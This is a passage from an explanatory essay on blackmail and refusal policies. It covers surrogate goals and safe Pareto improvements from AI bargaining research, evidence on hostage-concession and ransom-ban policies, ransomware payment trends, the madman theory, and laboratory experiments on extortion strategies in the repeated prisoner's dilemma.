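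The running example shows the first risk. A target who knows that a refusal will now cost only some burnt banknotes may tell the negotiator to refuse three threats in five instead of one in five. The blackmailer's average then falls from 15.8 to 7.4, so they return to threatening the files. CLR considers two conditions that might prevent this. Under the first, each side makes the same demands as it would if the other had not joined. Under the second, each side makes the same demands as it would if it had known from the start that the other would not join. Someone who demands 60% whether or not the other side joins meets the first condition, but fails the second if they would have demanded only 50% had they known that the other side would not join. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

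If it is, the negotiator should come to care about the banknotes before anyone decides how often to refuse, so that whoever decides already has something to lose. CLR also worries that AI developers could accidentally rule out such schemes, for example by forbidding an AI system from ever changing its values, with no exception for a surrogate goal.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each side would choose to join. Each side submits a program that bargains as that side otherwise would. If bargaining fails and both programs are of this kind, each proposes less harmful outcomes, and they accept one that both proposed. Under the paper's assumptions, neither side ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded, so the target in the running example would lose at most 10.

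But the result assumes that the parties commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. It also assumes that they don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join. CLR reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may hold without independent commitments, but hasn't settled the question. This open question matters more for blackmail than for ordinary bargaining, because a blackmailer usually commits in order to influence the target.

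A surrogate goal improves on what the target would otherwise have done, but the target might do better still by changing its policy. In the running example, the target with the negotiator still loses 8 on average to each blackmailer. A target who always refused, without a surrogate goal, would lose less if fewer than 8% of blackmailers threatened it.

An agent can also combine a surrogate goal with refusal. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before trying tougher measures, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate. If a blackmailer then threatened a refuser by mistake, the refuser would lose nothing as long as the threat was to burn the banknotes. But a blackmailer who punishes refusers to frighten other people would still release the files, unless those people had also learned to fear the burning of banknotes.

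## Do refusal policies work in practice?

The longest trial of a public refusal policy began in March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. The gunmen's demands included the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to "blackmail demands". Hours later the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian. American governments have officially refused concessions to terrorists ever since. Jenkins (2018) notes in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that the policy grew out of Nixon's answer, not from a review of the alternatives.

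The central argument for refusing assumes that threateners foresee the refusal and threaten only people they expect to pay. Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation in 1972, writes that kidnappers may not fit this assumption, because they may not know about a refusal policy, believe it, or care about it.

### Do kidnappers avoid countries that refuse?

The best evidence that refusal policies work comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The study sorts countries into three groups by how often kidnappers of their citizens won concessions. Its statistical model estimates when the underlying rate of kidnapping changed and how much the kidnappers' past successes raised it. Depending on the group, successes led to 64–87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26–57% more over the longer period from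 1978 to 2013. In a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler says that each hostage freed by a concession leads to roughly one new kidnapping.

Jenkins reports how often kidnappers in the study won a concession:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
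| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Governments that refuse and governments that pay differ less than their reputations suggest. Holding an American still brought a concession about one time in ten, though some of those concessions probably came from another government. With the running example's payoffs, threatening over an American after 2001 would earn a kidnapper 20 × 0.107 − 0.893 = 1.2 on average, and threatening over a hostage from the ten paying countries would earn 4.0. The kidnapper would prefer a hostage from a paying country but would still expect to gain by threatening over an American.

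New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped. The think tank collected public reports on 1,185 Westerners seized by terrorist, militant and pirate groups since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. France and Britain have similar populations and very different records on ransom, yet kidnappers took almost the same number of people from each. The totals aren't adjusted for how many people of each nationality were living or travelling within the kidnappers' reach, which could easily hide an effect of policy.

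They also can't refute Brandt and colleagues' claim that kidnappers would have taken even more Americans and Britons if their governments had conceded more. Sandler accepts that Americans will be "the No. 1 target no matter what we do".

Geography is a confounder in the model too. Jenkins points to evidence that al-Qaeda groups carried out many kidnappings after 2001 in formerly French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. A group that moves into such a region will kidnap more Europeans and collect more European ransoms, even if it ignores government policy. The model could then attribute the rise in European kidnappings to ransom payments when geography caused it.

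Kidnappers can choose victims by their government's policy only if they at least know the victims' nationality. In a 2015 study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded that jihadist groups often take whoever they come across. In their data, nationality affects what happens to hostages but not who is taken. Jenkins examined 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who probably knew nothing about American policy, carried out 18 of them. The perpetrators of another 118 are unknown, but most were apparently gangs that wanted cash and didn't mind whether a government or a family paid it.

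Kidnappers who know the US policy against concessions have had reasons to doubt it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. The captors freed individual hostages as the arms arrived, but kidnappers took new ones to trade. The US government has also let families and companies pay ransoms and let other governments make concessions on its behalf. Americans may see these as separate matters, but Jenkins doubts that terrorists do.

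Other kidnappers want something that refusal can't deny them, such as publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse for a killing they had already planned. A group that gains recruits by murdering a hostage on camera does not lose by carrying out its threat. It doesn't meet the definition of a blackmailer, so the case for refusing doesn't imply that refusal will deter it.

The histories of individual countries give better evidence that some kidnappers choose targets by what they expect to get. In 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Guerrillas then kidnapped the German ambassador and won the release of 40 prisoners, and later the Swiss ambassador and won the release of 70. Argentina's government refused such demands, so guerrillas there turned to companies, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. This is how a selective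 blackmailer should behave, but Argentina's refusal moved the threats to other people instead of ending them. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it.

Jenkins thinks the fate of the kidnappers matters more than either. Within the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom has remained limited because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In the running example, if the blackmailer's expected loss from arrest exceeds the 20 they hope to collect, they have no reason to threaten even a target who is certain to pay.

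*Negotiating with Terrorists* analyses 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Later terrorism increased as the share of events that ended in successful negotiation rose to a moderate level, but tended to fall at higher levels. The study counts terrorist attacks of every kind, so it does not directly contradict Brandt and colleagues, but it suggests that the damage from conceding may not grow steadily with each concession. In West Africa, too, ransoms are linked to attacks only in some cases, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, which summarises a 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga.

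### What refusal costs people already taken

Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransoms, such as the United States and Britain, fare much worse. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. From 2001 to 2016, captors of all kinds murdered 90 Western hostages, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. The Islamic State group (ISIS) held four Americans in Syria, all of whom died. It released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held there.

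The main confounder is that jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons, whose governments were fighting them. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist captors killed 32% of their British hostages, while other captors killed 6%. The British government had the same policy towards both groups, so the policy alone can't explain the difference, although private parties paid ransoms to some of the non-jihadist captors. But jihadists also regard France as an enemy, and they released French hostages much more often.

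France comes closest to a test within one country. It tried to take a harder line in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that. But the harder line included armed rescues, and at least five of the 12 hostages died in raids or in reprisal for them. France also kept paying some ransoms, including to ISIS in 2014.

Combining the two sets of findings gives an estimate of whether refusing saves hostages' lives overall. The highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues implies that if the United States made more concessions, terrorists would kidnap 187 Americans for every 100 they kidnap now. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 12% of Western hostages who weren't American. At that rate, 22 of the 187 would die, so refusing saves lives only if captors kill fewer than 22 of the 100. Jihadists actually killed 47% of their American hostages, so the policy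 saves lives only if hostility to the United States, and not the refusal to pay, accounts for much of the gap between the two rates. The calculation leaves out the ordeal of the 87 extra hostages and anyone a group kills with the help of ransom money. Jenkins doubts that the policy deters kidnapping but still thinks the government should not pay, partly because ransoms help groups kill other people.

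Laws against private payment create the same problem for families. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but can have unintended consequences, including deaths. Families also find ways around such limits. Italy and Colombia outlawed payments for a time, but according to Jenkins this had little apparent effect. The Institute for Security Studies reports that Nigerians increasingly turned to crowdfunding ransoms on social media after their government tried and failed to criminalise ransom payments in 2022.

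### Ransomware: more refusals and more attacks

Ransomware gangs make far more threats than political kidnappers. A gang breaks into an organisation's computers, encrypts or steals its files, and demands money to decrypt them or keep them private. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and just under 29% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

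Payment rates are lower still in more recent figures from firms that help victims. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) says that nearly 80% of incidents end without payment. Another firm, GuidePoint, handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, and just under 21% of those clients paid, down from half of 18 clients a year earlier. Hinton points out in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) that this is only about six payers. GuidePoint's cases also tend to be severe.

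The number of attacks that ransomware gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, though it should have fallen if each refusal made gangs less willing to attack. Counts for the third quarter of 2026 set new records. Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks, and Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports 2,830 victims.

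These counts overstate the growth if they rely on the websites where gangs name their victims. Gangs mostly name organisations that haven't paid, so every refusal can add a name to the list. Official figures avoid this problem but are older. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, used reports from financial institutions to count 1,512 incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024. These figures have the opposite bias, because banks are more likely to notice an attack when somebody pays, but they show no collapse in the number of incidents.

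Ransomware gangs have continued because attacks are still profitable. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* puts their income at $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it traces more payments. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment more than quadrupled. This is consistent with the theory. In the running example, a blackmailer who collects from 28% of targets still earns about 4.9 per threat, and threatening strangers remains profitable until 95% of targets refuse.

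One gang, CL0P, has met refusal rates that high. It has repeatedly used a flaw in popular business software to steal data from many of the software's users at once, then demanded money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many paid. The last column comes from multiplying Coveware's figures.

| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Number that paid |
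|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The share of victims that paid fell by 90% between the first campaign and the third, but the number of payers probably rose, because adding another victim cost the gang almost nothing. Coveware recorded no payments in the Cleo campaign, though it sees only part of the market and may have missed some. Near-universal refusal did not stop CL0P from attacking again in 2025, through Oracle's business software. Very few of the Oracle victims paid, even though the stolen data were sensitive and most victims couldn't tell what the gang had taken. Coveware expects gangs to return to encrypting files, which puts more pressure on victims. A blackmailer should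 escalate in this way when targets refuse small threats but give in to larger ones.

### Do gangs look for victims who will pay?

Gangs are somewhat selective, mostly choosing victims by how much they could pay and how badly they would suffer. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* describes groups that pursue only large companies that seem able to pay high sums, while others, such as Akira, ask medium-sized ones for less. The Silent Ransom Group studies law firms' websites and phones senior partners, because leaked client files would ruin a firm's reputation. In *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), Coveware says the sensitivity of an organisation's data affects how selective attackers are, but many still take the easiest route in. Chainalysis, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments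 Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, agrees that gangs "remain highly opportunistic".

None of this shows that gangs spare an organisation because they predict it will refuse. Victims seldom announce a policy beforehand, and those that pay usually try to hide it, so a gang has little evidence of how a victim will respond. It also learns most about a victim after breaking in, when it has already spent most of the effort and money the attack requires. Making the demand then takes very little more, whatever answer the gang expects.

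The fall in payments is also weak evidence that victims follow policies of refusal. Coveware attributes it to victims realising that paying buys less than they used to think. When police took down the gang LockBit in 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer data from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid for its deletion, but a second group turned out to have samples. Leaked chat logs later named several victims who had paid the Silent Ransom Group to keep their cases secret. If the blackmailer may release the files even after payment, a victim can refuse because paying isn't worth it, even if it doesn't care about deterring anyone.

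### Laws against paying ransoms

A ban on payment makes refusal a public rule backed by a penalty, the device Schelling recommended to potential victims. On 3 December 2026 the British government confirmed that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) calls the ban the first of its kind. It is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill, as Martin explains in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026).

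Other organisations will still be free to pay. An earlier proposal would have required victims to get a licence first, but under the new plan they will only have to disclose a payment afterwards. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours.

Some American states already ban public bodies from paying. North Carolina passed a law in 2021 that forbids state agencies and local governments to pay or even communicate with the attackers, and Florida forbade its agencies, counties and cities to pay in 2022. A state law is unlikely to deter a gang that scans the internet for vulnerable software, because the gang may break into a county's network before it knows whose network it is. A national ban is easier to notice, but gangs that notice it may turn to private companies, as the guerrillas did in Argentina. So a fall in attacks on hospitals would not be enough to show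 that the British ban had worked. Researchers would also have to check whether attacks on exempt companies had risen, which the reporting rule should make easier.

### Do leaders gain by seeming mad?

Roseanne McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) tested Ellsberg's idea that a blackmailer might profit from seeming irrational by comparing political leaders, including Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi. McManus, a political scientist, distinguished leaders who seemed to have extreme aims from leaders who seemed not to weigh consequences at all, and found that the most useful reputation was for extreme commitment on one issue. An opponent can satisfy such a leader by giving way on that issue, but has little reason to expect peace in return for a concession to a leader who seems mad about everything.

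McManus then built a statistical measure of leaders' reputations from news reports. *Crazy Like a Fox? Are Leaders with Reputations for Madness More Successful at International Coercion?* (2021) finds that a reputation for madness makes it harder to deter challenges in general and sometimes harms a leader in a crisis. But a slight reputation for madness may help in a crisis under some conditions. The main confounder is that starting reckless disputes may cause both the reputation and the bad results.

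*Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) avoids that problem by assigning the reputation at random. In five survey experiments, Joshua Schwartz found that perceived madness gave a leader a limited advantage over foreign opponents but considerably reduced support at home. The respondents were not running governments, so their answers show how people judge such threats but are only indirect evidence of what a threatened state would do. Together, the studies give a blackmailer little reason to cultivate a reputation for general madness.

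### Extortion in the laboratory

Experimenters can control what each player knows, which isn't possible in real kidnappings. They usually have players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can extort the other in this game without sending any message. The extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a fixed probability that depends on what happened in it. One such rule is:

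- after both cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13;
- after cooperating against a defector, cooperate with probability 1/2;
- after defecting against a cooperator, cooperate with probability 7/26;
- after both defected, defect.

With these probabilities, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does, no matter how the other player acts.

| How often the other player cooperates | Extortioner | Other player |
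|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

If the other player merely adapts, by trying small changes and keeping those that raise its own payoff, it ends up cooperating every time, because more cooperation always raises its payoff. The extortioner then gets nearly twice as much as the other player.

A player who understands what the extortioner is doing can also defect until the extortioner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game. Holding out lowers the target's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so the extortioner has more reason to give way. This is less promising in the running example, where the blackmailer has less to lose, and it achieves nothing against an extortioner who will never change. If both players use the rule above, neither can get more than 1.

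In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had each participant play repeatedly against either an extortionate or a generous computer program. A generous program earns less than its opponent whenever the two fall short of full cooperation. The extortionate programs earned more than each of their human opponents, but less than the generous programs did. People facing extortion held back some cooperation even though this reduced their own earnings, and it reduced the extortioner's earnings even more.

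The participants therefore resisted extortion only partially. Their resistance made extortion less profitable than generosity, but the program followed a fixed rule and couldn't change its behaviour in response, so the participants lost by resisting and gained nothing in return.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Zhijian Wang and colleagues ran longer games and told participants that their opponent was a computer. The extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. After people had time to learn, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Game length and participants' knowledge both differed from the 2014 experiment, so comparing the two experiments can't show which difference mattered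 more. But the result fits the idea that people resist partly to change the other side's behaviour, and give in when they learn that it won't change.
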